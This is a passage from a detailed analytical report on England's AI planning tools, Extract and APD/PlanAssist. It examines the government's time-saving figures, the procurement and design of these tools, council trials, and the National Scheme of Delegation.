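The assumption about poor drafts has a fairly small effect on the overall saving. i.AI thinks it is too pessimistic, because every draft it saw in testing was at least partly right. The overall saving in this example would be 58% if a poor draft still saved a quarter of the work, or 46% if an officer lost five minutes on it before starting again. A larger uncertainty is that i.AI timed only a few users, in test conditions. It says that its confidence in the time estimates is low.

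### Where the 255 hours come from

In June 2026 the government said in *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that Extract would save the average council around 255 hours, down from more than 500. The release did not give a period for the saving or include i.AI's warning about low confidence. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), Google DeepMind's post about the same announcement, gave the saving as 255 hours "a year".

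The saving is a one-off, because a council only has to convert each document once. i.AI calculated it for a council with about 600 documents, which is close to the average council's entire collection. Creating digital records for all of them would take 515 hours by hand (roughly 51 minutes per document) and about 260 hours with Extract (roughly 26 minutes), a saving of 255 hours. The council will go on making new orders, but far fewer than 600 a year, since the present collection took decades to build up.

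The 600 documents also include those that councils have already converted. i.AI estimates that 20–25% of the national total is on the Planning Data platform, though the share varies widely by type. The last column below uses the midpoint of each range.

| Document type | Estimated total in England | Already on the platform | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 12,000–12,400 | 86–88% | about 1,600 |
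| Article 4 directions | 9,000–16,000 | 18–30% | about 9,500 |
| Tree preservation orders | 175,000–215,000 | 16–20% | about 160,000 |

Conservation areas, the type that Extract handles best, make up only about 1% of the missing records. If 75–80% of the 190,000 to 240,000 documents are missing, that is 142,500 to 192,000 documents, or 410 to 550 for each of the 348 authorities that i.AI expects to publish data. At 25.5 minutes saved per document, the average council would save 175 to 235 hours.

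Even that is probably too high, because records missing from the platform may exist in digital form elsewhere. From a small sample, i.AI estimates that 40–75% of councils have put data on tree preservation orders online in some format, and 50–85% have done so for Article 4 directions. Many of these councils need to reformat their data, as the testers had said in December, and Extract doesn't do that. A council with all its orders on paper could save far more than one that has kept digital records for years.

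### The 250,000 hours

Multiplying 255 hours by 348 councils gives a one-off total of about 89,000 hours for the whole country. Counting only the records missing from the platform gives 61,000 to 82,000 hours. Boring Magic puts the saving at 75,000 to 95,000 hours for only 100,000 documents, or 45 to 57 minutes each, which would require nearly every draft to be good. At i.AI's average saving, the total for the same number of documents would be 42,500 hours.

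None of these totals is close to the 250,000 hours a year that ministers have quoted since June 2025. That figure is the government's estimate of the time officers spend "manually checking these documents", and the government has never explained how it was calculated. It can't be the time spent on digitising, because converting every one of these documents by hand, at 515 hours per council, would take about 179,000 hours in total, which is 71,000 fewer than the estimate for a single year.

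It is more likely an estimate of the time officers spend looking things up while they deal with applications. Divided by the government's figure of 350,000 applications a year, it comes to 43 minutes per application, which is plausible for that kind of work. A digital map could save some of this time every year. But nobody has published a measurement of how much, and officers also have to read local plans and other policy documents, which Extract doesn't process.

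The government's wording became bolder over time. *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* said Extract would "power new types of planning software" that would cut the 250,000 hours. A year later, the press release described Extract as cutting them by itself. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026), a summary of that day's news reports, presented the whole 250,000 hours as the saving. An equal share of the 250,000 hours would be about 718 hours a year for each council, and it would be time spent, not time saved. A reader who saw both the 250,000 and 255 figures would naturally mistake 255 hours for that share.

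In *Is new AI tool the secret ingredient for ending planning delays*, the law firm Browne Jacobson doubted that Extract could slash delays on its own, partly because those hours are a modest share of planning officers' working time. Eliminating all 250,000 hours would free the equivalent of roughly 150 full-time staff across England, at about 1,650 working hours a year each, or less than half a post per council.

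### Fifty councils in the first weeks

Extract opened to all councils on 4 June 2026. This met the government's deadline of spring if spring is counted as lasting until the June solstice. The team demonstrated Extract that day at the Museum of Liverpool to staff from around 60 councils, at an event run by Open Digital Planning, a network of councils modernising their planning services. Extract is free to use, and staff log in with a government email address. i.AI knows of no earlier case of a central government team building an AI service and rolling it out to local government, according to its project page *Building better planning*.

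On 17 June MHCLG reported that 50 councils, about one in seven in England, were actively using the tool. They had processed more than 1,000 documents, mostly tree preservation orders. That is an average of about 20 documents per council, so many were probably still trying it out. Andrew Powell of Stoke-on-Trent City Council, which had helped to develop Extract, said that the data from the council's small sample was "100% accurate".

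MHCLG said councils processed the 1,000 documents in the "first few weeks", but the launch was only 13 days earlier, so the count may include some earlier use. Even if councils had processed them all in those 13 days, they would need five to seven years at that pace to process the missing records. The pace should rise as more councils join, but MHCLG does not appear to have published a new count since June.

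The next document types are section 106 agreements and planning conditions. A section 106 agreement is a legal agreement in which a developer commits, for example, to provide affordable homes or pay towards a school. Planning conditions are requirements attached to a permission, such as limits on construction hours. MHCLG told a reader who commented on the launch post that it would run a closed pilot for both types over the following weeks. It hoped to add them to Extract, depending on feedback, because councils had named them among the documents that would make the biggest difference to their work.

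Both types are mainly text, which Extract reads well, but the evaluation did not test how reliably it identifies who owes what and when. MHCLG does not appear to have announced any results from the pilot. In its June 2026 press release, the government did not repeat its 2025 target of digitising all planning documents by the end of 2026. Its goal was instead to create three national datasets, one for each type of document that Extract already handled, and it gave no date for them.

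## 2025 to May 2026: commissioning and designing a tool that drafts assessments

Extract gives officers better records to search, but they still have to do the assessment themselves. On 27 October 2025 the government began looking for a company to build a tool that would draft the assessment for them. MHCLG was the buyer, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes i.AI, ran the competition. The requirements grew out of i.AI's work on Extract, according to the invitation sent to shortlisted bidders, *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* (Hall, 2025). The government wanted to find out what it could do by combining digitised planning data with the most capable AI models.

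### What the government asked for

The tool was to start with householder applications and then expand to the rest of the "other" category, which includes advertisements, changes of use and listed building consents. According to DSIT's tender notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025), the whole category makes up 69% of planning applications. The June 2026 claim that householder applications alone make up "nearly 70%" almost certainly comes from this figure.

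DSIT wanted to cut processing times from eight weeks or more to about four, and eventually to reach near-instant decisions on simple cases. But it excluded from this target the steps that software can't speed up: the 21-day consultation, site visits, notices to neighbours, replies from outside bodies and committee dates. A council could meet the target and still take seven weeks to decide an application if the three weeks of consultation came on top of the four. The government also asked for a drastic reduction in officers' working time but set no figure.

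DSIT / MHCLG's *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements. The tool had to identify the relevant national and local policies, find similar past decisions, recommend an outcome and write a report explaining it. It also had to use data on conservation areas, Article 4 directions, tree preservation orders and listed buildings. Every factual claim in a recommendation needed a citation that an officer could check. The tool had to work with Idox and Arcus, which many councils use to manage their cases, and with newer software from the Open Digital Planning network.

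Under the requirements, the tool must not issue a decision without an officer's sign-off. Officers must be able to choose a different conclusion, and the tool must record how often they do. It must flag cases where its confidence is low or policies conflict. A permanent log must cover every step, including the model version used. If the main AI provider fails, the tool should switch to a second or third, and officers should be able to continue by hand if none is available.

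The government also asked for capacity to process 5,000 applications a day, about four times the number that all councils in England receive on an average working day. A tool that meets this requirement should be able to handle the national volume. However, all of these were requirements for bidders and are not evidence of what the finished tool does.

### Sixty known cases and three unseen ones

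Thirty-five suppliers applied. DSIT scored their written answers, giving the most weight (40%) to technical ability in AI, and invited the top five to bid. They were AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava, Google Cloud and PA Consulting.

Each bidder had to build a working prototype at its own expense. The original plan gave them two weeks in early December. After the timetable was delayed, they had from 18 December to 12 January, which was longer but included Christmas and New Year.

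DSIT supplied 60 past planning cases with their outcomes. The bidders had to run at least ten of them and report four results:

- how many cases the prototype failed to finish
- how many decisions it got right
- how many it got right for the right reasons
- how many applications it wrongly recommended for approval

They also had to go through at least three cases in detail. Hall asked them to show which policies the prototype had cited, how it dealt with conflicting policies and missing information, and how it took public comments into account. They also had to point out anything the council's officer had missed. This was sensible, because the officer's decision is not always the only right answer.

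Hall scheduled a two-hour session in Whitehall for each bidder on 13 or 14 January 2026. For 20 minutes of the session, the bidder had to run its prototype live on three cases it had never seen. Councils had decided these cases but not yet published the decisions, so bidders could not look them up and they could not have been in any model's training data. This made the live run the most reliable part of the test, but three cases are very few. The results on the other 60 cases were less reliable because bidders had the answers while building their prototypes and could keep adjusting a prototype until its output matched.

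Planners and other experts judged the prototypes, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). The demonstration counted for 40% of the final score, the written bid for 40% and the price for 20%. Within the written bid, social value (wider benefits such as apprenticeships) was worth ten points, and the section on what the tool would do was worth nine.

### Why wrongful approvals need their own count

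Councils grant 90% of householder applications, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a tool like this. If the 60 cases had the same mix, with 54 approvals and 6 refusals, a program that approved everything would match the officers' decisions 90% of the time, even though it got every refusal wrong.

The government also wanted the tool to report an F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall:

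F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If approval counts as the positive result, precision is the share of the tool's approvals that officers had also approved, and recall is the share of the officers' approvals that the tool also approved. The program that approves everything has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives it an F1 score of 0.95. If refusal counts as the positive result, the same program scores 0, because it never refuses an application. An F1 score for this tool therefore means little unless the government says which outcome it counts as positive.

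Hall dealt with this problem by making bidders count wrongful approvals separately, as "critical errors". But the marking scheme did not require a low number. A bidder could earn full marks for counting the errors accurately, explaining them thoroughly and presenting a detailed plan to reduce them.

That is fairly reasonable for a prototype built in under four weeks. Ten typical cases would include only about one refusal, so a bidder might have avoided wrongful approvals by luck. Even a prototype that got all ten decisions right could have a true error rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The competition could show which bidder had the most promising approach, but not whether any prototype was reliable enough for a council to use.

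### The contract

On 5 February 2026 DSIT named Google Cloud EMEA, Google's Dublin-based cloud business, as the winner. DSIT's award notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), gives the price as £6.9 million before VAT and £8.29 million including VAT, against an estimate of £10 million. Press reports usually put the price at £8.2 million. The notice does not give the bidders' scores.

The procurement record published by the Cabinet Office (2026) lists Google DeepMind and Faculty as subcontractors. MHCLG signed the contract on 21 April and it began on 5 May, more than three and a half months after the start date in the first timetable. It runs until 4 August 2028, with an option to extend it by a year.

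The work starts with a three-month alpha, followed by a year of wider testing and development and then a year of support. MHCLG can end the contract after any phase with 30 days' notice, for example if the likely benefits no longer justify the cost or if councils do not want to continue. It may therefore not spend the full £8.29 million.

The tender called for two councils in the alpha, but MHCLG took on three: Barnet, Camden and Dorset. It chose them because their areas and computer systems differ. The next phase was to bring the total to at least 12 councils, which together had to handle at least 50,000 applications a year.

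Under the terms that Hall set out, MHCLG owns most of what Google and its partners build for the project, including the workflows, the code that interprets planning policy, the links to councils' systems, the officers' screens and any training data made from planning decisions. Google keeps its AI models and any improvements to them. MHCLG could in principle hire another company to maintain the software, but the tool would still need an AI model from Google or elsewhere.

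### From application form to draft report

The public accounts of how the tool works date from June 2026, about six weeks after the contract began. Larter and Thacker, writing for Google DeepMind, list its main functions, and MHCLG adds a few more. The journalist O'Malley gives much more detail about the design, which he describes as behind-the-scenes information.

The tool sorts incoming applications and points out missing information. This could save officers time even if the rest of the tool worked poorly. It then extracts the key facts about the site and puts them on one screen. O'Malley reports that the facts can be as specific as the type of house or the length of one wall in one room.

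Next, it looks for the constraints on the site and the national and local policies that apply. This step depends on the kind of data Extract produces, so a misplaced boundary could make an assessment wrong even if the later reasoning is sound.

The tool then provisionally checks the proposal against each policy and gives an exact citation for the officer to verify. O'Malley describes a screen that splits the reasoning by criterion and links each conclusion to the guidance or legislation behind it. Language models sometimes misquote a document or invent a rule, and a link to the precise passage helps the officer spot these errors quickly.

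It also reads the consultation letters and picks out the main objections. Only objections on planning grounds carry weight, so a useful summary has to do more than count them.

Finally, the tool drafts the officer report, including the reasons and any conditions on the permission. The officer can edit the reasoning and approve or refuse the application. The tool keeps a record of its work at each step.

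MHCLG says that balancing competing considerations remains the officer's job. However, the tender notice listed "planning balance evaluation" among the processes the tool should assist with, and the questionnaire required a recommended outcome. It is hard to see how the tool could draft reasons for approval without weighing the considerations in some way. The officer starts from a balance that the software has already written, but can reject it.

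The table shows where the evidence for each feature comes from. "Makers" covers the accounts by Google DeepMind and MHCLG.

| Feature | Makers | O'Malley | Required in the tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags missing information | Yes | – | Yes |
| Extracts facts about the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds individual wall measurements | – | Yes | – |
| Checks policies and gives citations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
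| Finds relevant past decisions | Yes | – | Yes |
| Summarises or analyses public comments | Yes | – | Yes |
| Drafts the report | Yes | – | Yes |
| Records each step | Yes | – | Yes |
| Uses many narrow AI agents | – | Yes | – |
| Uses "judge" agents to check the work | – | Planned | – |
| Flags questions for human judgement | – | Planned | Partly: low confidence and policy conflicts |
| Runs on Gemini 3 Pro | "Gemini" only | Yes | – |

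In June 2026 O'Malley named Gemini 3 Pro as the tool's model, but the tender required a design that let the supplier change models, so later versions may use a different one.

### Many small jobs instead of one large one

According to O'Malley, APD uses teams of AI agents. Each agent is a language model with one small task, such as checking whether the house is a bungalow or finding one piece of guidance in a long document. Other parts of the system can then use its answer. The simplest design would be to give one model the whole application and all the policies and ask whether the council should approve the application.

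This makes the tool easier to test. If the final recommendation is wrong, a developer can find the intermediate answer that caused the error. The developer can also test the depth-measuring agent on its own, using hundreds of drawings. Splitting up the work helped a great deal in the *Plan2Map* tests of old planning maps, although that was a different task.

The disadvantage is that small errors add up. If an assessment depends on 20 facts and the agents get each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, assuming the errors are independent. Nearly one assessment in five would contain at least one wrong fact, though many of these errors would not change the outcome.

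Faculty's planned "judge" agents are meant to reduce this problem. O'Malley had heard that they would check other agents' work before an officer saw it. If they corrected four out of five errors, the error rate for each fact would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and about 96% of assessments would have all 20 facts right. The gain would probably be smaller, because a judge that uses the same model and the same blurred drawing may well make the same mistake. A judge that uses a different model, or checks the fact against a different document, should catch more errors.

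Other agents would identify the points where a person has to decide. O'Malley's example is a policy that new development must be in keeping with the local character. Measurement can't settle whether a proposal complies, and a tool that gave a simple pass or fail would hide the need for someone to make a judgement.

### Illustration: a rear extension in a conservation area

The house, the council's policies and the tool's responses in this example are all invented, to show how the steps fit together.

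The owner of a house in a conservation area applies to build a single-storey rear extension. It would stick out 4.2 metres from the back wall of the house, measured on the outside. The end wall is 35 centimetres thick, so the room inside would be 3.85 metres deep, and the floor plan shows both depths. The extension would be 3.2 metres high and stand 60 centimetres from the boundary with the neighbour.

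The tool first classifies this as a householder application for a rear extension. It detects that the plans leave out the neighbour's windows, and the officer asks the owner for a corrected drawing. The new drawing shows that the middle of the nearest window is 3.4 metres from the boundary, and so 4 metres from the side wall of the extension.

The tool then extracts the dimensions, materials and house type from the form and drawings. It finds that the site is in a conservation area but has no Article 4 direction or protected trees. It also finds five relevant policies in the local plan.

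One of these protects the neighbour's daylight. The council draws an imaginary line from the middle of the neighbour's window, at 45 degrees towards the extension. The back walls of the two houses are level and the extension is 4 metres to the side of the middle of the window, so the line reaches the extension 4 metres out from the back wall. Any extension deeper than 4 metres crosses the line.

| Policy | Correct figure | Correct result | Result if the tool reads the depth as 3.85 m |
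|---|---|---|---|
| No deeper than 4 m | 4.2 m | Fails by 20 cm | Passes |
| No higher than 3.5 m | 3.2 m | Passes | Passes |
| At least 50 cm from the boundary | 60 cm | Passes | Passes |
| Does not cross the 45-degree line | 4.2 m deep, line at 4 m | Fails by 20 cm | Passes |
| Preserves or enhances the character of the conservation area | None | Officer decides | Officer decides |

The first four policies require measurement and arithmetic. For the last, the tool can collect facts such as the type of brick, the shape of the roof and whether the extension would be visible from the street. It can also quote the council's description of the area and find decisions on similar extensions nearby. Whether the extension would harm the area's character is still a matter of judgement, so a good draft would set out the considerations and leave the conclusion open.

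The neighbour has written to object that the extension would block her light and lower the value of her house. The tool should include her point about light in the assessment and note that the effect on the house's value is not a planning matter.

With the correct depth, the draft lists two small breaches of policy. The officer could still approve the extension, on the grounds that 20 centimetres does no real harm, or ask the owner to shorten it by that much. The officer could also refuse it, particularly if the neighbour's room is already dark.

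### How one wrong dimension reaches the draft

Suppose the agent looking for the depth picks the inside measurement, 3.85 metres. The number is printed on the drawing and is a plausible depth for an extension, so it doesn't look wrong.

The agent that checks the depth policy compares 3.85 with 4 and records a pass. The daylight check uses the same figure and also records a pass. The tool then drafts a reply to the neighbour's objection, stating that the extension meets the council's daylight standard. The draft assessment recommends approval, and its section on character may describe the extension as modest and within the council's limits, which could influence the officer on the one question that was supposed to be left open.

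It also proposes a common condition, that the owner must build the extension according to the approved drawings. Those drawings show an outside depth of 4.2 metres, so if the council grants permission on these terms, the permission will include the mistake and the owner can lawfully build the deeper extension.

The policy citations would not expose the error, because an officer who followed the link for the depth policy would see that the draft gives the 4-metre limit correctly. The officer would have to check the drawing to find the mistake. The tender's requirement for citations on factual claims could help if the tool links each measurement to its place on the drawing.

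If a judge agent is given only the draft and the policies, it will miss the error, since 3.85 is less than 4. If it rereads the depth from the side elevation, a drawing of the extension from the side, it should get 4.2 metres and can flag the mismatch. A simple rule that the floor plan and the elevation must show the same depth would also catch the error, without another AI model.

If the tool's log works as Larter and Thacker describe, a developer could later trace the mistake to the step that chose the wrong number, and see that both the depth and daylight checks had used it. But this would help the neighbour only if somebody checked the log before the officer signed the decision.

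## 17 June 2026: what the government announced and promised

MHCLG and DSIT announced the two tools on 17 June 2026, the day of Google Cloud's summit in London. The ministers behind the announcement were Matthew Pennycook (housing and planning) and Ian Murray (data and modern digital government).

By 17 June, Extract had been open to every council for 13 days, while APD was a prototype that officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset had been testing for about six weeks. In *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the government called the trial areas "three English counties", though Barnet and Camden are London boroughs.

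i.AI also linked Extract to some larger gains. Extract's data can feed newer planning software, which i.AI credits in *Building better planning* with 60% fewer invalid applications and 45% less processing time. i.AI does not explain where or how anyone measured this, and the gains come from the other software rather than from Extract.

### What the government promised for APD

| Promise | Conditions |
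|---|---|
| Four weeks instead of eight for an average householder application | An aim, with no date |
| Trials in up to 10 more councils later in 2026 | Good results in the three trial councils |
| National availability from 2027 | Successful trials |
| A qualified officer reviews and approves every assessment before the decision | None |

The four-week figure was a goal DSIT had set in the tender, not a result of the trials. Planning Portal's *Planning news 6 November 2025* (2025) reported it two months before the bidders demonstrated their prototypes. The government published no trial results with the announcement. It also referred to halving "decision times" without mentioning that the tender's target excluded the consultation period and site visits.

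Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, was more definite, saying the work "will help cut approval times on simple renovations in half". The government called Faculty a UK company, but Accenture had recently bought it, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*.

### "By 2027", "from 2027" or possibly in 2027

In the main text of the press release, the government promised to roll the tool out nationwide "by 2027" if it succeeded. Read literally, that left little more than six months. In the notes for editors, it planned a national rollout "from 2027", subject to successful results, which sets only the earliest date.

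Two days later MHCLG was more cautious, describing a "potential wider rollout in 2027" that would depend on the evidence. Larter and Thacker made the firmest claim, writing for Google DeepMind that the government plans to make the tool available to all councils from 2027, with no condition attached. Google's cloud business also left out the condition in its post *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision*, but warned that results are "early and experimental".

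The timetable is more consistent with the cautious version. MHCLG would decide at the end of the summer whether to extend testing to nine more councils for 12 months. That would bring the total to 12, the minimum in the tender for that phase. A 12-month trial starting in autumn 2026 would end in autumn 2027, so any earlier national rollout would begin before the trial had finished.

### The National Scheme of Delegation

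The government used the same press release to promote a reform that involves no AI. Earlier in June, it had laid regulations before Parliament that leave decisions on every householder application to officers. The regulations set up a National Scheme of Delegation, which divides applications into two lists.

Officers must always decide Schedule 1 cases, which include householder applications, small housing and commercial developments, and some technical consents. They also normally decide Schedule 2 cases, which cover most other planning applications and consents for work on listed buildings and protected trees. A Schedule 2 case goes to committee only if it meets set criteria and a nominated officer and a nominated councillor both agree to send it there.

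For example, an estate of 80 homes might qualify because it raises an "economic, social or environmental issue of significance to the local area". The House of Lords committee that scrutinises new regulations objected in its *Sixth Report* that this wording leaves considerable room for interpretation.

Individual councillors also lose the power to call a case in to committee. Pennycook told MPs that a council could still let its councillors ask for a Schedule 2 case to be considered, according to Birketts' *The week that was*.

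Officers' share of decisions has been stable at 96% since 2014, according to Foot Anstey's *The National Scheme of Delegation*. Committees made only about 2,500 decisions in January to March 2026, so moving all of them to officers would increase officers' decisions by less than 4%. Officers already assess the cases that go to committee, and MHCLG expects them to save time on supporting committee meetings, which should offset the extra work.

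The principle of a national scheme was much more contentious. The government's spring 2026 consultation on the draft regulations received 611 responses, more than half of them from individuals. According to the UK government's *Planning committee reform* (2026), many of these individuals opposed any national scheme because they feared losing local democratic oversight. The government kept the scheme but moved the start date from 30 September to 31 October to give councils more time to change their constitutions.

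Both Houses approved the regulations on 30 June, and the government made them on 15 July. They have been in force since 31 October 2026, except in national parks and the Broads. Miller (2026) noted in *Who Decides* that councils would get no grace period.

Some councils have complied reluctantly. Central Bedfordshire adopted the rules in November despite a backlash from its councillors, according to Bedford Independent's *Central Bedfordshire Council reluctantly adopts controversial national planning rules* (2026). Under MHCLG's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government must publish a review of the rules by 31 October 2028. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants the review a year earlier, according to Eichler's *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* (2026).

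### Do faster decisions on extensions lead to more homes?

The government tied the announcement to its target of building 1.5 million homes during this Parliament. Loft conversions don't add dwellings, so APD can contribute only indirectly. It would lead to more homes only if it saved officers time, councils spent that time on housing schemes, and a shortage of officer time was delaying those schemes.

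Planning officers do seem to be short of time. The Home Builders Federation, the housebuilders' trade body, says that 90% of planning departments are under-resourced and estimates that they need 2,660 more officers, according to *Councils pocket £200m in developer fees as planning delays persist* (Eichler, 2026). The federation and Paragon Bank also found that 85 councils received an average of almost £600,000 each between 2022 and 2025 from planning performance agreements, in which developers contribute to the cost of handling complex schemes on an agreed timetable. The federation has an interest in the matter, but its members would be unlikely to pay these sums if they thought officers' time made no difference.

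APD could make up only a small part of the shortfall. The householder applications it targets probably take up well under half of officers' hours, because they are only about half of decisions and an extension takes less work than a housing estate. MHCLG, however, wrote that they make up around 70% of an officer's workload.

With 151,900 householder decisions a year and 1,650 working hours per officer, each hour saved per application frees the equivalent of 92 officers. Saving three hours per application would free about 276, roughly a tenth of the shortage. To cover the whole shortage, the tool would have to save 29 hours per application. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) later reported that the tool cut assessment time by up to 58%. Even a 58% cut would save 29 hours only if officers had been spending 50 hours on each application.

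The announcement did not require councils to spend the saved time on housing. A council short of money could leave a vacancy unfilled instead. An officer who has only dealt with extensions may also not be ready to negotiate over a 500-home estate.

Evidence suggests that planning delays hold back building. In one survey, 76% of small and medium-sized developers put them among the three main supply-side factors that limit how many homes they can deliver. This figure appears in *Planning committee modernisation* (2026), an opinion by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the quality of the government's impact assessments. Research by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) found that planning backlogs had significantly delayed projects at 80% of practices, and that more than 10% had abandoned projects.

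But these surveys cover delays across the planning system, and some of those delays have little to do with how quickly officers work. Committees make nearly 40% of decisions on major housing schemes. Most meet monthly and discuss two to four applications at each meeting. A third of appeals over major housing schemes come after a committee rejected the officer's advice and refused permission, and developers win 79% of those. An appeal can add around 200 days, although the RPC asked MHCLG to clarify whether that was an average or a maximum.

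The delegation scheme tackles these delays directly, but MHCLG expects its effect on housing supply to be "small and uncertain". MHCLG values the scheme at £824.8 million over ten years, about 87% of which is developers' savings on the cost of capital tied up in a site while they wait. The RPC was not fully convinced by this estimate, because the time savings behind 58% of the benefits rest on anecdotal evidence. A tool for home extensions is unlikely to add many homes when even a reform of housing decisions is expected to have little effect on supply.

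National policy and the state of the market probably matter more. Badii, Datta and Kulka (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications*, found that the number of homes proposed in outline applications rose by 107% between 2024 and 2025, after the government revised national planning policy in December 2024. They caution that this does not prove the reform caused the increase. The increase gives officers more work, which strengthens the case for saving their time. It also shows that developers can propose far more homes without councils deciding on extensions any faster. Developers still need finance, workers, materials and buyers after they get permission.

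Larter and Thacker give 2029 as the deadline for the 1.5 million homes. If most councils got APD in late 2027, a large scheme that benefited might receive permission in 2028, leaving about a year to build. Miller cited reports in June 2026 that the government could miss its target by up to 40%, or 600,000 homes. APD could be well worth having for people who want to extend their homes, but it would probably do very little to close that gap.

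### First reactions

Professional bodies welcomed the announcement, though much of their praise was for Extract. Mike Keily, chair of the Planning Officers Society, called Extract "a game changing tool" because it makes data trapped in PDFs available to other systems. Wei Yang, of the Digital Task Force for Planning, praised it for similar reasons. Neither mentioned APD. ADEPT, the association of council directors responsible for planning and transport, supported digital innovation without naming either tool.

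RIBA's president, Chris Williamson, welcomed the government's "willingness to experiment" with AI for handling applications, given the delays his members faced, but wanted architects and planners to keep "critical human oversight" to protect design quality. Graham Stallwood of the Planning Inspectorate also stressed human control and said his organisation was following the work closely. All these comments appeared in the government's own publications, which were unlikely to include hostile ones.

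MHCLG listed the Royal Town Planning Institute among the bodies that had welcomed the tools but did not quote it. The institute had been more cautious the year before. Its head of practice and research, Daniel Slade, said AI could make planning more efficient and effective but that inaccuracies and security problems posed serious risks, according to Specification Online's *RTPI releases best practice advice for planners working with AI* (2025). He wanted AI tools to support planners' professional judgement, not replace it.

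Ross Houston, Barnet Council's cabinet member for homes, said the tool could significantly reduce processing times and that joining early gave the council a direct influence on the design. His colleague Naisha Polaine expected the time saved to "contribute significantly" to the borough's housebuilding targets, but gave no figure. MHCLG reported that planners who had started testing APD saw it as a way to make their jobs more satisfying and more efficient, but did not say how many planners it had asked.

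MHCLG also acknowledged that planners and the public had concerns about AI in public services. Besides Browne Jacobson's doubts about Extract, there were objections about who would be accountable for a wrong decision.

MHCLG described the national press coverage as positive. The Times focused on Extract, while The Telegraph reported that AI would suggest decisions on extensions and loft conversions. Politico highlighted that APD overlays information on Ordnance Survey maps and uses Google Street View. In the trade press, Housing Today and *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) followed the press release closely and quoted nobody who did not appear in it.

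## May to December 2026: the council trials and the extension to more councils

The three councils that began testing APD in early May 2026 had all volunteered. Barnet, in outer London, has one of the busiest planning departments in the country, according to its cabinet member Ross Houston. Camden is a densely built inner London borough, and Dorset is largely countryside and small towns. MHCLG wanted this range of places and council software to test how robust the prototype was. The range is good for finding faults, but councils that volunteer may have officers who are keener than most on new software, which could make the results better than other councils would get.

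MHCLG intended this first phase, the alpha, to show whether the prototype had real value for officers. It expected to change the tool substantially during the phase, so the results it announced in October may come from a rather different version from the one officers began using in May.

### No live applications in Camden

Camden council said in reply to a freedom of information request that its officers had not used the tool on any live applications by October 2026 (Osley, 2026, *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications*). The council had given the project team about 100 recently decided householder applications to help develop the tool. It expects to use the tool on live cases in a later beta phase but has no date for this.

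No application in Camden was decided with the tool's help, so nobody can have measured a change in decision time there. Officers could still have measured assessment time, for example by timing themselves as they worked through an old case with the tool. Osley does not report whether Barnet and Dorset used live applications.

### Two versions of the 58%

APD was called PlanAssist by the time the results came out, but it was developed under the same contract, with the same companies and the same three trial councils. On 31 October 2026 Larter and Thacker reported that it reduced assessment times for householder applications by "up to 58%". According to Osley, the government said the tool had cut officers' time on key tasks by 58%.

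These claims could describe quite different savings. "Up to" normally introduces the best result, perhaps from one council or one type of extension. If the three councils had saved 58%, 40% and 25%, the average would be 41%. If the key tasks took three hours of a five-hour assessment, a 58% saving on those tasks would shorten the whole assessment by 35%.

Osley and Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, both covered the results without giving the number of applications or officers, an average, a comparison group, an error rate, or how often the tool's recommendation matched the council's decision. MHCLG does not appear to have published an evaluation of PlanAssist with these figures, although i.AI published one for Extract.

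Without a comparison group, the 58% is hard to interpret. An officer who reworks a case she has already decided will be faster the second time, with or without AI. If officers instead compared their time using the tool with their own estimate of how long a case normally takes, that estimate could easily be wrong by a third. A fair test would give similar, unfamiliar cases to officers working with and without the tool, and count the time they spend checking its draft.

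The 58% also doesn't show whether the tool can halve decision times, as the government hoped in June, because it measures only assessment time.

### From three councils to fifteen

The government is extending the trial to 12 more councils, which brings the total to 15. In June it had planned to add nine, according to MHCLG, or up to ten, according to the press release. Osley names two of the new councils, Westminster and Lambeth, but not the other ten.

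The government also said that it would offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027. In June it had made national availability conditional on successful trials. If the new councils start no earlier than November 2026 and test the tool for 12 months, as MHCLG planned, they will finish around the end of October 2027 at the earliest. MHCLG would then have about two months to analyse the results and act on them.

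### A 58% cut in an eight-week case

The owner from the start of this account applied for a rear extension, and the council received the complete application on 7 September 2026. The officer's hours and the queue in this example are invented.

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Complete application arrives | Monday 7 September |
| Letters reach the neighbours | Monday 14 September |
| Earliest lawful decision | Monday 5 October |
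| Officer's work on the case, without the site visit | 5 hours |
| Time the officer has for such work | 25 hours a week |
| New files ready for the officer | 5 a week |
| Files already waiting on 5 October | 20 |
| Decision | Monday 2 November |

The officer spends five hours on each file and finishes five files a week, so the owner's file waits about four weeks after the comment period closes. The officer spends five of the roughly 300 working hours in eight weeks on the owner's extension.

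PlanAssist now cuts those five hours by 58%, to 2.1 hours. If nothing else changes, the owner gets her decision 2.9 hours sooner, which is about 1% of the working time in the eight weeks. Cutting the full eight weeks by 58% would mean a decision after 23 or 24 days, on 30 September or 1 October, which would be unlawful because the neighbours can comment until 4 October.

To cut decision times from eight weeks to four, the council has to shorten the queue. An officer who still spends 25 hours a week on these applications, but only 2.1 hours on each, can finish almost 12 a week. Five new ones arrive each week, so the queue shrinks by about seven a week and is gone in three weeks. After that, the officer can decide an application within a day or two of the end of the comment period, about four weeks after it arrived.

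| Time saved per file | Use of the freed time | Files finished per week | Time to clear the queue | Decision time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | All on the queue | 11.9 | 3 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 58% | Half on the queue, half on housing schemes | 8.5 | 6 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 35% | All on the queue | 7.7 | 7–8 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 20% | All on the queue | 6.3 | 16 weeks | About 4 weeks |
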